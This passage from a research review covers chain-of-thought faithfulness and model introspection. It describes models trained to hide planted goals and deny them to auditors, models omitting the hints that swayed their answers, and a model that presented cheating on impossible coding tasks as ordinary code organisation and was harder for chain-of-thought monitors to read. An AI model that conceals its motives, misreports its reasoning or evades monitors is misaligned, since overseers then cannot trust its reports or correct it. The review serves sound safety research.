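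The Llama version shows the effect of the penalty most directly, because it gave roughly the right explanation before concealment training and a false one afterwards. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) found the same change in models with 14 other hidden behaviours, such as flattery and secret political loyalties. Many of these models readily confessed until the researchers trained them not to. Training that explicitly penalised confessions produced stronger concealment than training on examples of discreet replies alone.

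This is closer to lying than the arithmetic explanation is, because the model had the relevant information and stated something else. But it may not have intended to deceive. It could have learned to give harmless reasons when asked about its odd behavior, as the dog in Smith and colleagues' comparison learned to whine at the door. The Llama version kept denying its goal even when the AI questioning it knew about the biases and could ask about them directly. That looks more like a habit than a strategy adapted to the listener, though a determined liar might do the same. Lindsey and colleagues traced the biased replies rather than a denial, so their graphs can't settle whether the model intended to deceive.

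### What the researchers already knew

Lindsey and colleagues already knew the goal that Marks and colleagues had planted, which biases to look for, and which prompts would trigger them. Their transcoder's training data also included the documents that described those biases. This experiment, like the cosine one, therefore doesn't show that circuit tracing would find a motive nobody suspected. The auditing teams didn't know the goal, but there were documents for them to find. Anthropic points out that a motive arising in ordinary training might not come from any identifiable data.

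A planted goal may also be unusually easy to detect. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the internal activity of 33 models before and after training on a narrow subject. The differences revealed the subject even when the models were reading unrelated text, though these traces were probably stronger than realistic training would leave. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools for looking inside models helped investigators somewhat with models trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training, but hardly at all with models trained on demonstrations.

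Artificial training can also make a behaviour harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) studied 19 small models with planted habits. A simple tool for reading internal activity worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). According to their paper, the original hidden-goal study measured only how often the model showed its planted behaviour, not what else the training had changed, so it is hard to know whether this model was easier or harder to investigate than one with a natural motive would be. *Would this change your answer* (2026) also says it is unclear whether success with planted behaviours carries over to natural ones.

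One part of the method needs less prior knowledge. Researchers could list the features that become active whenever a model answers as the assistant, whatever the subject, and examine what they represent. Lindsey and colleagues suggest this as a way to find a model's most ingrained characteristics. Sheshadri and colleagues tried something similar on the Llama version, using a sparse autoencoder that was not trained on the planted documents. One of the 20 features most active at the start of the assistant's replies was also active wherever the model acted on a bias. But in the original Llama model, the same feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical subjects, so an investigator who didn't know about the biases might well have overlooked it.

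## Written reasoning tested across many problems and models

Each mismatch traced so far comes from one prompt or a handful of similar ones, so these cases don't show how common mismatches are. To estimate a rate, researchers need a test they can run on thousands of questions. The most common test is to put a hint in a question and check whether the model mentions it.

### How often models mention a hint

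Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese reasoning model, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They looked at the replies in which a hint had changed the answer and calculated

faithfulness rate = (replies that mention the hint) / (all replies the hint changed)

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) reports that, for some kinds of hint, models mentioned the hint in as few as 25% of the chains of thought where it decided the answer.

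Young's own test covers 12 newer and older open reasoning models. It uses 498 exam questions, each with six kinds of misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. In 10,506 of about 35,000 replies, the model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Reasoning models write their thinking separately from the answer they give the user, so Young searched both for words connected with the hint:

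| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Thinking doesn't mention it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

The thinking mentioned the hint in about 88% of these replies, but the answer mentioned it in only 33%, so someone who read only the answers would miss most of these mentions.

Where models mentioned the hint depended heavily on the kind of hint. When they followed a professor's opinion, 58.8% of replies mentioned it in both the thinking and the answer. When they followed an earlier answer, 72.2% mentioned it only in the thinking. The results also varied widely between models. GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, mentioned the hint in its thinking 93% of the time but in none of its 819 answers, while only 19.6% of replies from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B mentioned it in the thinking alone. Young suggests that models may learn to leave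 hints out of their answers because training rewards only correct answers, but the study doesn't test this.

The 88% can't be compared directly with Chen and colleagues' 25% because the two figures measure different things. Young's search terms include "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can appear in a chain of thought for reasons unrelated to the hint. The search also counts the hint as mentioned when the model cites a professor's opinion, says it will ignore it and then follows it anyway. For the professor hints, the search found a matching word in the thinking in 97.5% of cases. In a companion study, Young had a Claude Sonnet model judge the full chains of thought, and it rated only 53.9% of those cases faithful.

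Young also counts a reply as influenced whenever it gives the hinted wrong answer, and doesn't check what the model would have answered without the hint. Some of these replies may be ordinary mistakes that happened to match the hint, so the model had no influence to report. The results therefore don't show that newer models report the influence of hints more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did.

A rate also doesn't show how an unmentioned hint affected the answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes several possibilities. The hint might lead to a step so illogical that the model would reject it without the hint, or it might slightly bias many steps. It might act early, when the model frames the question, or late, when it weighs the evidence. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by restarting the reasoning at different points, as Duszenko did with sycophantic replies.

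### Classifying steps by the shape of their graphs

Hint tests work only when researchers have planted the cause of the model's answer. Attribution graphs don't have this limitation, but reading them by hand takes hours. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2026), Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues instead trained a classifier on the graphs' structure.

The researchers used per-layer transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to trace a graph for each step in the model's written reasoning, then pruned it. From each graph they calculated statistics, including how many features were active, how strongly they were active, which layers they were in and how densely they were connected. A classifier learned which combinations of these statistics went with wrong steps.

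They tested it on arithmetic expressions, true-or-false logic expressions, and GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. A program checked the steps in the first two. For GSM8K, a larger Llama model checked the steps, and the researchers reviewed many of its judgments.

| Problems | AUC of the graph classifier | AUC of the best other method | Correct steps flagged when it catches 95% of errors |
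|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 92% | 76% | 37% |
| True-or-false logic | 76% | 59% | 79% |
| School word problems | 70% | 63% | 80% |

All three scores are well above chance, so the shape of a graph carries information about errors, and more than the other methods found in the model's output or vectors. But the last column shows that the classifier raises far too many false alarms to be a usable detector. Only 0.2% of the logic steps were wrong, so among 100,000 such steps it would catch 190 of the 200 errors but also flag about 79,000 correct steps. Zhao and colleagues say the method takes too much computation for routine checking and offer it as a way to study errors.

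Errors also look different from one kind of problem to another. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 57% on the word problems, and one trained on the word problems scored 46% on logic, slightly worse than guessing. Training on all three kinds together restored most of the performance, so the classifier seems to have learned several separate patterns rather than a general sign of bad reasoning.

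In one case, the researchers used a graph to correct an error. Asked to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9, but then wrote 7 × 14 = 98 instead of first adding the other 7. The classifier flagged this step, and the graph showed an unusually active feature for multiplication in the last layer. When the researchers set that feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the correct answer, 147.

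That example also shows why detecting wrong steps is different from detecting unfaithful ones. The model wrote a multiplication because a feature for multiplication was active, so the wrong step seems to have been faithful. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of 36 + 59, every step was correct, but the explanation described carrying a 1, which the model had not done. A perfect version of Zhao and colleagues' classifier would flag the mistaken multiplication but not the unfaithful explanation.

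### A detector aimed at unfaithfulness

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, tried to detect unfaithful reasoning, also in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They reasoned that the computation behind a faithful chain of thought should resemble the chain, sentence by sentence.

They first choose a few tokens in each sentence to trace, picking those that the model was uncertain about and whose replacement would change the rest of the sentence or what followed. This cuts the number of traced tokens by more than 60%. A small network then compresses each sentence's graph into one vector that represents the computation. To represent the text, they average the model's layer 15 vectors for the written sentence's tokens and pass the result through another small network.

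This gives two diagrams of the same chain, one for the text and one for the computation. In both, the nodes are sentences, and the links connect sentences that follow one another or have similar vectors. The unfaithfulness score is the distance between the diagrams:

s = min over π of Σ [α (A(i,j) − B(k,l))² + (1 − α) ‖xᵢ − yₖ‖²] πᵢₖ πⱼₗ

Here xᵢ is the vector for written sentence i, and yₖ is the vector for the computation behind sentence k. A and B give the link strengths in the two diagrams, and α sets how much the links count compared with the vectors. The weights π match sentences in one diagram with sentences in the other, and the formula uses the matching that gives the smallest total. If the diagrams are identical, s is zero.

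The distance s means little until the small networks are trained. Shen and colleagues trained them on chains that people had labelled faithful or unfaithful, lowering s for the faithful chains and raising it above a set margin for the unfaithful ones. On new chains, the method agreed with the labels 69% of the time for logic questions, 78% for questions that invite common misconceptions, and 77% to 78% for algebra and biomedical questions. An AI judge that read only the text scored between 53% and 74%. Zhao and colleagues' method, retrained on the same labels, scored 68% on the misconception questions and 63% on algebra, and ran out of memory on the other two sets.

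The advantage is less clear by F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms. On the logic questions, the new method scored 60.8 and the AI judge 59.4.

The labels are a more serious problem. The annotators applied written criteria to what they could observe, looking mainly for reasoning added after the answer and for chains whose steps don't connect. They had no record of what the model had computed, so a score of 78% measures agreement with their judgments of the text. They would probably have labeled a plausible, well-connected but unfaithful chain as faithful, and training on that label would have taught the detector to do the same.

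It is also unclear how much the circuits contribute. Shen and colleagues tested simpler versions of the method, but none that left out the circuits. A stronger test would check whether the detector finds chains already shown by an intervention to be unfaithful.

### Evidence that models compute answers as they write

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, reached a more reassuring conclusion with a narrower question: does a model already have its answer before it starts writing the steps? They gave nine open models, with 3 to 34 billion parameters, problems such as

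A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?

Three worked examples showed the models how to set out the solution. They had to copy the equations, write B = 5, substitute it into the first equation and then write A = 6.

The researchers trained probes to read the values of A and B from the models' vectors at every token and layer. Before the written steps began, the best probes could identify A only 18% to 26% of the time, depending on the model. During the steps, they identified it at least 93% of the time. B became readable first, shortly before the model wrote it, and A followed. When a problem included a third variable that wasn't needed for the answer, the probes for Qwen2.5-7B identified it at most 44% of the time, which suggests that the model didn't calculate it.

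To test whether the written steps mattered, Kudo and colleagues copied internal activity from one problem into another. Suppose a model is solving a problem whose answer is 6, and receives activity from a similar problem whose answer is 7. If it then answers 7, the copied activity influenced the answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the answer changed in this way when they copied activity from the written steps, but rarely when they copied it from the original question. The answer depended mostly on the most recent equation that gave the values it needed.

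The probes found some information about B before the written steps began, with up to 67% accuracy in the largest Qwen model. But in Qwen2.5-7B, replacing the activity at the point in the question where the probes could partly read B had almost no effect on the value the model later wrote. Some other models showed a weak effect. So most models apparently started working out B while reading the question, then largely worked it out again in the written steps.

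This is good evidence that the steps produced the answer, but it supports only part of the claim in the paper's title. The evidence doesn't show how a model got from "2 + 3" to "5" in a single forward pass, which is where Haiku's account of its addition went wrong. Kudo and colleagues also don't address whether something in the prompt determined the steps. So Haiku's cosine calculation could pass this kind of test, because its final answer followed from the invented value of 0.8.

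### Steps that come too late to matter

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured the effect of each written step separately. They introduced an error into one step, such as changing 15 × 2 = 30 to 15 × 2 = 32, and deleted everything after it. They then compared the model's confidence in the correct answer with its confidence after the full, unaltered chain:

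L = (score of the correct answer − score of the best wrong answer) / S

effect of the step = 100 × (L before − L after) / |L before|

S is the typical spread of the model's scores, which makes different models comparable. If the correct answer's lead falls from 4 to 1, the effect is 75. If the lead grows from 4 to 6, the effect is −50, meaning the model was more confident with the damaged chain.

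Ye and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on word problems, logic puzzles about invented creatures, and a bracket-matching task. They call the step with the largest average effect the "reasoning horizon". They place it 70% to 85% of the way through the chain and conclude that later steps have little or negative effect on the answer.

The paper's own results span a wider range, with the horizon falling 63% to 100% of the way through the steps. It came at step 5 or 6 of 8 in the word problems, between steps 9 and 11 of 12 in the bracket task, and between steps 11 and 16 of 16 in the logic puzzles. For two of the three models, the last step of the logic puzzles mattered most, so their reasoning on those puzzles had no ineffective ending.

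If a written step has little effect on the model's answer, that doesn't necessarily mean the step is unfaithful. Suppose a model has calculated the answer to a word problem by step 6 and uses the last two steps to restate it. An error in step 8 will have little effect because the correct number is still there in step 6. The last two steps waste computation, but they don't misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a step the model ignores from one that earlier steps have made unnecessary.

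The result for Gemma-2-9B on the logic puzzles is harder to explain away. The model got 99% of them right, yet damaging its written chain raised its confidence, with an average effect of −52.5. Ye and colleagues conclude that Gemma already had the answer and that the written steps interfered with it. Since a damaged chain is also shorter, part of the gain in confidence may come from the deleted text rather than the error. Either way, Gemma evidently didn't depend on the full chain as the other two models did.

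In the bracket task, probes recovered the nesting depth of the brackets from Gemma's vectors 82% of the time, but the model never answered correctly. A model can represent information without using it, as with the rhymes that Ma and Rui studied.

### Why the results differ

All four of these studies of models' internal activity or confidence used a version of Llama 3.1 8B, so differences between models can't be the whole explanation. The studies set different tasks and counted different things as failures:

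| Study | What it measures | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Young | Words connected with a hint | Following the hint without mentioning it |
| Zhao and colleagues | The shape of each step's graph | A wrong step |
| Shen and colleagues | The distance between the text and the computation | A chain that people labelled unfaithful |
| Kudo and colleagues | When values become readable and where changes affect the answer | An answer fixed before the steps |
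| Ye and colleagues | Confidence after an error in one step | A step that makes little difference |

Kudo and colleagues chose problems that require written steps, and expect that results may differ on simpler tasks. In the study that made Gemma 2 argue that Messi plays basketball, for example, probes could predict the answers to sports questions before the model wrote any reasoning, but did poorly on a logic task that required several steps. Gemma's behaviour on Ye and colleagues' puzzles suggests it could solve them without writing much down, but on the word problems the same model lost most of its confidence when a step was wrong.

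Difficulty depends on the model as well as the problem, since one model may have to write out a sum that another can do in a single forward pass. When a multiple-choice question comes with a hint, the model can copy the hinted answer however hard the question is. We should therefore expect more unfaithful chains of thought on those questions than on Kudo and colleagues' equations, where the model has no answer to copy.

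Even when a chain affects the answer, it may not show what the model relied on. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, therefore compare what a step logically needs with what actually helps to predict it. For each step Aᵢ, they identify the earlier steps that justify it, σᵢ, and the remaining earlier steps, ρᵢ. With q as the question, the two kinds of dependence are

D₁ = Σ I(Aᵢ; ρᵢ | q, σᵢ)

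D₂ = Σ I(Aᵢ; σᵢ | q)

I(X; Y | Z) is the information Y gives about X once Z is known. The sums include the final answer as well as the steps, and the unfaithful share is D₁/(D₁ + D₂). For example, suppose a model writes "the answer is probably 18", then "9 eggs at $2 each", then "so she earns $18". The second line fully justifies the third. If the earlier guess makes the third line more likely than the second line alone would, the extra dependence counts as unfaithful.

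This method could reveal a chain built around an early guess, which Ye and colleagues' test might treat as faithful. But the method compares written steps only with one another, so it could miss an answer the model has chosen but not written down. Earlier steps may also help predict a later one just because the model repeats its own phrasing.

On mathematics problems and questions that require combining several facts, Liu and colleagues found that models' predictions were consistently more uncertain when a larger share of the chain of thought was unfaithful. The unfaithful share had only a weak or inconsistent link with whether the answers were correct. A model's accuracy is therefore little help in judging whether its chains of thought describe its internal computation faithfully.

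These figures range from near zero to well over half because each measures a particular failure on a particular kind of task, so none is an overall rate of unfaithfulness. Chains of thought look most trustworthy on tasks that models can't do without them.

### Newer models write less of their reasoning

The number of such tasks is shrinking, as Lindsey noted of Claude Mythos 5.2. OpenAI reported a similar change when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought.

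OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* introduced 13 evaluations of monitorability, which is how well an observer can work out what a model did from the evidence available. The observer is another AI model, called the monitor, which sees the chain of thought, the actions and final answer, or all of these. Some evaluations add a hint or other change to a task, and the monitor judges whether it affected the answer. In others, the monitor identifies which steps the model took to solve a problem, or whether the model's work has some property, such as cheating on a coding test. The monitor's score is the share of positive cases it recognises multiplied by the share of negative cases it recognises. A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.72.

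OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that monitors reading only the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with Sol for most lengths of reasoning. Most of the overall gap arose because Astra wrote shorter chains, some of them empty or nearly so, which often omitted or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. Among longer chains, the gap largely closed in several tests. A short chain may be faithful in what it includes, so the problem is mainly omission.

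In two tests, the gap remained even when the chains of thought were long. One test added a patient's opinion to a health question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's chain of thought contained what looked like independent reasons, much like the replies that Chen and colleagues counted as unfaithful. However, Astra's final answers cited the opinion more often than Sol's did. This is an improvement in the final answer, where Young found models least open, so a monitor should read the answer as well as the reasoning.

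On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary code organisation, while Sol more openly described bypassing the rules. OpenAI considers this consistent with an increase in motivated reasoning, but not proof that Astra was deliberately hiding anything.

OpenAI thinks that Astra has less need to write out its reasoning and less tendency to do so. The UK AI Security Institute measured the need more directly by having models solve competition mathematics problems without writing any reasoning. It estimated the length of problem that each model could solve half the time at 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure. If the increase is even roughly right, Astra can solve in a single forward pass many problems that Sol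 had to work through in writing, and only methods that examine the model's internals could show how it does so.

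## Experiments on whether models can report their internal states

A user can ask a model how it reached an answer even when it hasn't written out all of its reasoning. The model's reply could draw on the vectors left by its earlier computation, or it could just imitate the way people describe their thoughts. The user can't tell which from the conversation.

### What a report has to depend on

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for calling a model's report introspective. Two of these are that the report is accurate and that it depends on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. A model that says it is a transformer is correct, but it may have learned to say so in training without inspecting its internal state.

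The report must also depend on the state through a route inside the model. A model that notices from its last few sentences that it keeps mentioning the sea doesn't meet this condition, because any reader could notice the same thing. Finally, the model has to represent the fact that it is in the state. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love", then ask what it is thinking about. It may answer "I am thinking about love" only because the stimulation made "love" the most likely word to come next. The report is true, but the model didn't represent anything about itself before writing it.

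### Injecting a concept

To test whether reports depend on internal states, Lindsey changed the states directly, a method called concept injection. For each of 50 random words, Lindsey asked the model to talk about the word, recorded its vector just before the reply, and subtracted the average vector for other words. The difference, v, roughly represents the concept. Lindsey then added it to the residual stream h at one layer while the model answered a different question:

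h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. The prompt explained that researchers could inject "thoughts" into the model and would do so in some trials. It then asked whether the model detected one and, if so, what it was about.

The yes-or-no question is important to the design because a vector for "bread" doesn't obviously make a model more likely to answer "yes." The vector does make the model more likely to write about bread, which could explain why it names the right concept. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model gave a coherent reply, reported an injection before mentioning the word, and named the right concept.

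Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. Some other Claude models also succeeded, but less often. None of the released models reported an injection in 100 trials without one. If Opus 4.1 reports a fifth of injections and never reports one falsely, a "yes" means that the trial contained an injection. A "no" is only weak evidence against one, because if half of all trials contain an injection, it lowers the probability from 50% to 44%.

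In one obvious failure, researchers injected "ocean" and the model denied detecting anything, then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Stronger injections could dominate the reply or make it incoherent.

Lindsey found that injections did not produce more yeses to unrelated questions whose answer was no, which suggests that the successes were not due to the model saying yes to everything. But the model depended on being told what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the rate of yeses from 20% to 42%, and only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had recognised the injected concept.

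Even a successful report can include invented details. For example, Opus 4.1 described one injected concept as "overly intense", which the experiment cannot confirm.

### Accepting a planted word

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to an ordinary request for an explanation. Users of some systems can write part of a model's reply, and the model continues as if it had written the words. Lindsey showed Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and wrote an unrelated answer such as "bread" into its reply. When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident.

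The model could have concluded that "bread" was an accident just by rereading the conversation, since the word had nothing to do with the sentence. Lindsey therefore repeated the test but injected the "bread" vector while the model was reading the sentence, before the planted word. Although the text was the same, the model called the word an accident less often and sometimes claimed to have intended it. Injecting an unrelated concept had less effect. Injecting "bread" after the planted word did not have a similar effect, so the effect depended on the model's state before the reply.

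This shows that a model's explanation of its previous output can draw on earlier internal activity. The model seems to have compared the word with what it had been about to produce, which would normally be a good way to detect inserted text.

However, the model also made up a reason why bread had come to mind, when the real cause was the researcher's injection. In one example the invented reason was so strange that the model backed away from it, but in another the model stated its reason confidently. The model had some access to a representation of the word, but apparently not to what had caused it.

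The effect was strongest just past the middle of the model's layers, while the model detected injected thoughts best about two thirds of the way through. Lindsey concludes that different mechanisms support the two abilities, so success at one gives little reason to expect success at the other.

### Repeating the test on open models

Other researchers ran the injection test on models with public weights. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested two of the largest, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, tested Gemma3-27B with 500 concepts.

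| Model | Reported an injection | Reported it and named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6% to 53.9% | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% to 31.7% | 0.7% to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma3-27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma3-27B, refusal weakened | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma3-27B, before chat training | 39.5% to 41.7% | – | 42.3% |

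The ranges for Qwen and Llama cover different injection layers, and the first two Gemma rows use a fairly weak injection. With a stronger injection, ordinary Gemma reported about 39% of injections. The false-alarm counts are also small, and finding no false alarms in 30 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%.

The last row shows why false alarms matter. Before chat training, Gemma reported injections about 40% of the time whether or not there had been one, so its reports didn't help distinguish the two cases. OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers released copies from each stage of training, could first tell the two cases apart after training on pairs of better and worse replies. Training on example replies alone didn't produce this ability.

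"Refusal weakened" means that Macar and colleagues removed a direction in the model's vectors that makes it refuse requests. They suspect that chat training teaches models to deny having thoughts, which would also suppress true reports. A small trained addition to the model's activity raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points without adding false alarms. So Gemma often had information about the injection that it didn't report.

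Prompts can matter as much as training. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel et al., 2026) tested whether models could detect a concept injected earlier in the conversation. According to Macar and colleagues, telling Qwen-32B how introspection might work raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%. But a document with similar information lowered Llama-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

### A thought or just something odd?

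Lederman and Mahowald looked at cases where the models detected an injection but named the wrong concept. Qwen and Llama most often guessed "apple", which made up 3,542 of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses. A model with partial access to "bread" might be expected to guess a related word, such as "toast" or "flour". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. A correct name may come later, when the injected vector pushes the model to say the word.

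An experiment that gave the models a clue supports this. The researchers put the injected word earlier in the conversation, in place of the model's usual "Ok". At one layer, this raised how often Qwen correctly named the word from 6.1% to 23.8%. The largest rise in its detection rate at any layer was smaller, from 22.7% to 34.1%.

They also found more bias towards "yes" than Lindsey had found. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection into another model as one into itself. Even at a layer and strength where it did better, it claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands, and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often than it made either of these claims, so bias doesn't explain the whole effect there, but it could explain a good part of it.

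Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested whether models can distinguish an injection from an odd prompt. In some trials, they did not alter the model's internal activity but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B passed the original test, but they often reported these prompts as injections too. When the researchers added "the prompt was manipulated" as a possible answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

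This undermines the claim that the models specifically detect interference with their internal activity. It is weaker evidence that they have no access to their states, because a prompt about an obsession may also put a model in an unusual state, which the model could then report correctly while misidentifying the cause. Singh and colleagues accept that their results don't prove the models lack introspection, and they couldn't test Lindsey's Claude models.

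They also re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels that researchers calculated from the models' own vectors. One such label described whether a model favoured what it had learned in training or a contradictory statement in the prompt. Llama 3-70B predicted one version of this label with 46% accuracy and Gemma-3-27B with 48%. Simple classifiers that used only the initial vectors for two of the names involved, before the model had processed them, scored 50% and 57%. Success at this task therefore doesn't require special access to the model's internal states.

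### Tracing the detector

Macar and colleagues used transcoders to find out how Gemma detects an injection. Normally, a group of "gate" features in later layers promotes the answer "No". An injection activates many earlier features, each of which responds to some kinds of unusual activity. These earlier features suppress the gates, which allows the model to answer "Yes".

The researchers tested this by returning the gates to their normal activity during an injection. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. But when they made the model begin its reply by reporting an injection, it still named the right concept 46.2% of the time, down from 57.7%. They then ran trials without an injection but set the gates to the values they had during one, and the model falsely reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time. This is good evidence that the reports have an internal cause, and that detecting an injection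 and naming its concept depend on largely separate mechanisms.

Whether this is introspection depends on the definition. Singh and colleagues point out that a program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a vector exceeded a certain length. The message would be accurate and have an internal cause, but the program wouldn't represent its own states in any richer sense. Gemma's circuit is more complicated because it combines evidence from many directions, but it could still be a detector of the same kind. For a user who wants to know how a model reached an answer, the definition matters less than how little information such a report gives.

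### Training models to explain themselves

Training might help models give better reports. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, researchers at Transluce and MIT trained models to answer three kinds of question about a target model. The first was what kind of text activates a given feature, and the researchers took the correct answers from a public collection of automatically written labels. The second was how the target's output would change if some of its internal activity were replaced, which they checked by replacing that activity. The third was how the target's answer to a multiple-choice question would change without a hint such as "Hint: A", which they checked by removing the hint.

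They compared a trained copy of the target with a different model trained on the same task:

| Question | Target | Copy of the target | Different model | Copy without this training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What activates this feature? | Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 70.3 (Qwen3-8B) | 40.1 |
| What would replacing activity do? | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% (Llama-3.1-8B) | 5.0% |
| What would removing the hint do? | Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% (Llama-3.1-8B) | 8.9% |

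(The first row gives an AI judge's score out of 100 for similarity to the label. The others give the share of exactly correct answers.)

The target's copy did better than the other model every time, even though both had the same training examples. But this advantage may come from the copy's similarity to the target rather than from anything special about explaining oneself. Llama-3-8B, an earlier relative of the target, described the target's features as well as the copy did, scoring 77.0. Lindsey cites Song and colleagues, who similarly found that models predict the outputs of similar models better and have no further advantage in predicting their own.

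The hint question is the most relevant to stated reasoning. Without training, Qwen rarely predicted that removing the hint would change its answer, and when the answer did change, it correctly predicted the new one only 10.3% of the time. Training clearly helped, but a trained copy could succeed by working out how it would answer without the hint. It would then correctly predict the hint's effect without having observed how the hint produced it. None of the three tasks required a model to describe the steps of a calculation.

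### Reporting what counts in a choice

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested something closer to a reason for acting. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, each of whom faced one kind of decision. Macbeth, for instance, was always buying a flat. The options differed in five respects, such as ceiling height, and the character chose the option with the higher score:

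score = w₁o₁ + w₂o₂ + w₃o₃ + w₄o₄ + w₅o₅

Here o₁ to o₅ describe the option, and w₁ to w₅ are random weights between −100 and 100. The models saw 50 choices for each character but never the weights. They could not guess the weights from common sense, because Macbeth, for example, was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

The researchers then used 50 new choices per character to estimate the weights each model was applying. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it would weigh each attribute. The correlation between the stated and estimated weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The original models, which had not learned the preferences, gave answers almost unrelated to these weights (0.10 and −0.01).

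Next, the researchers trained the models to state the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, close to the best result Plunkett and colleagues cite for people, about 0.80. At 0.75, the stated weights account for about 56% of the variation in the actual ones. The training also raised the correlation for preferences the models already had, from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini. This is encouraging, although common sense could have helped the models report those preferences.

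The models made no choices in the conversations where they reported weights, so they could not have inferred the weights by rereading their choices. But learning to prefer low ceilings may also have taught a model to describe itself as preferring them. It could then report the preference without examining any decision. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspected.

### Asking another model to read the activity

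An activation oracle avoids relying on the model to notice or report anything. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made oracles by training copies of a target model to answer questions about its vectors. They put placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt and, at an early layer, added a vector v from the target to the oracle's own vector h at each placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖

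This scales the added vector to the same length as h. The prompt then asks a question, such as whether the text was positive.

The training set had about a million examples. In about 600,000 of them, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the point where the researchers had taken the vectors. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text or questions about hidden instructions the target had received. The researchers could check all the answers because they had the original text.

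A harder test is whether an oracle can find information that isn't in the text. Karvonen and colleagues used models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool for examining the model's internals. They also trained models on facts about invented people, then gave the models only a person's name. When asked for details such as the person's favourite food, oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, and the oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku was right 35% of the time.

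The oracle had not learned these secrets or facts itself, so it must have got some of them from the vectors. But it was usually wrong, and it often gave an answer even when its confidence was low. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that answers from the public Qwen3 oracles were often too vague to disprove, and that the oracles confidently made things up when asked for details. Most of the training examples reward recovering the nearby text and paraphrasing it. Many apparent successes could come from doing this, in which case they would reveal nothing that isn't already in the transcript.

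A self-report and an oracle's description can therefore fail for different reasons. A model's self-report depends on what training taught it to admit or deny. An oracle can sometimes reveal information that the target model has learned to withhold, because the oracle generates the answer.

### From states to reasons

In the planted-word and choice experiments, researchers created the cause of the model's behaviour, so they could check whether the model reported it. Opus 4.1 gave a false reason for the planted word. GPT-4o described the weights behind its choices moderately well, and did so better after training.

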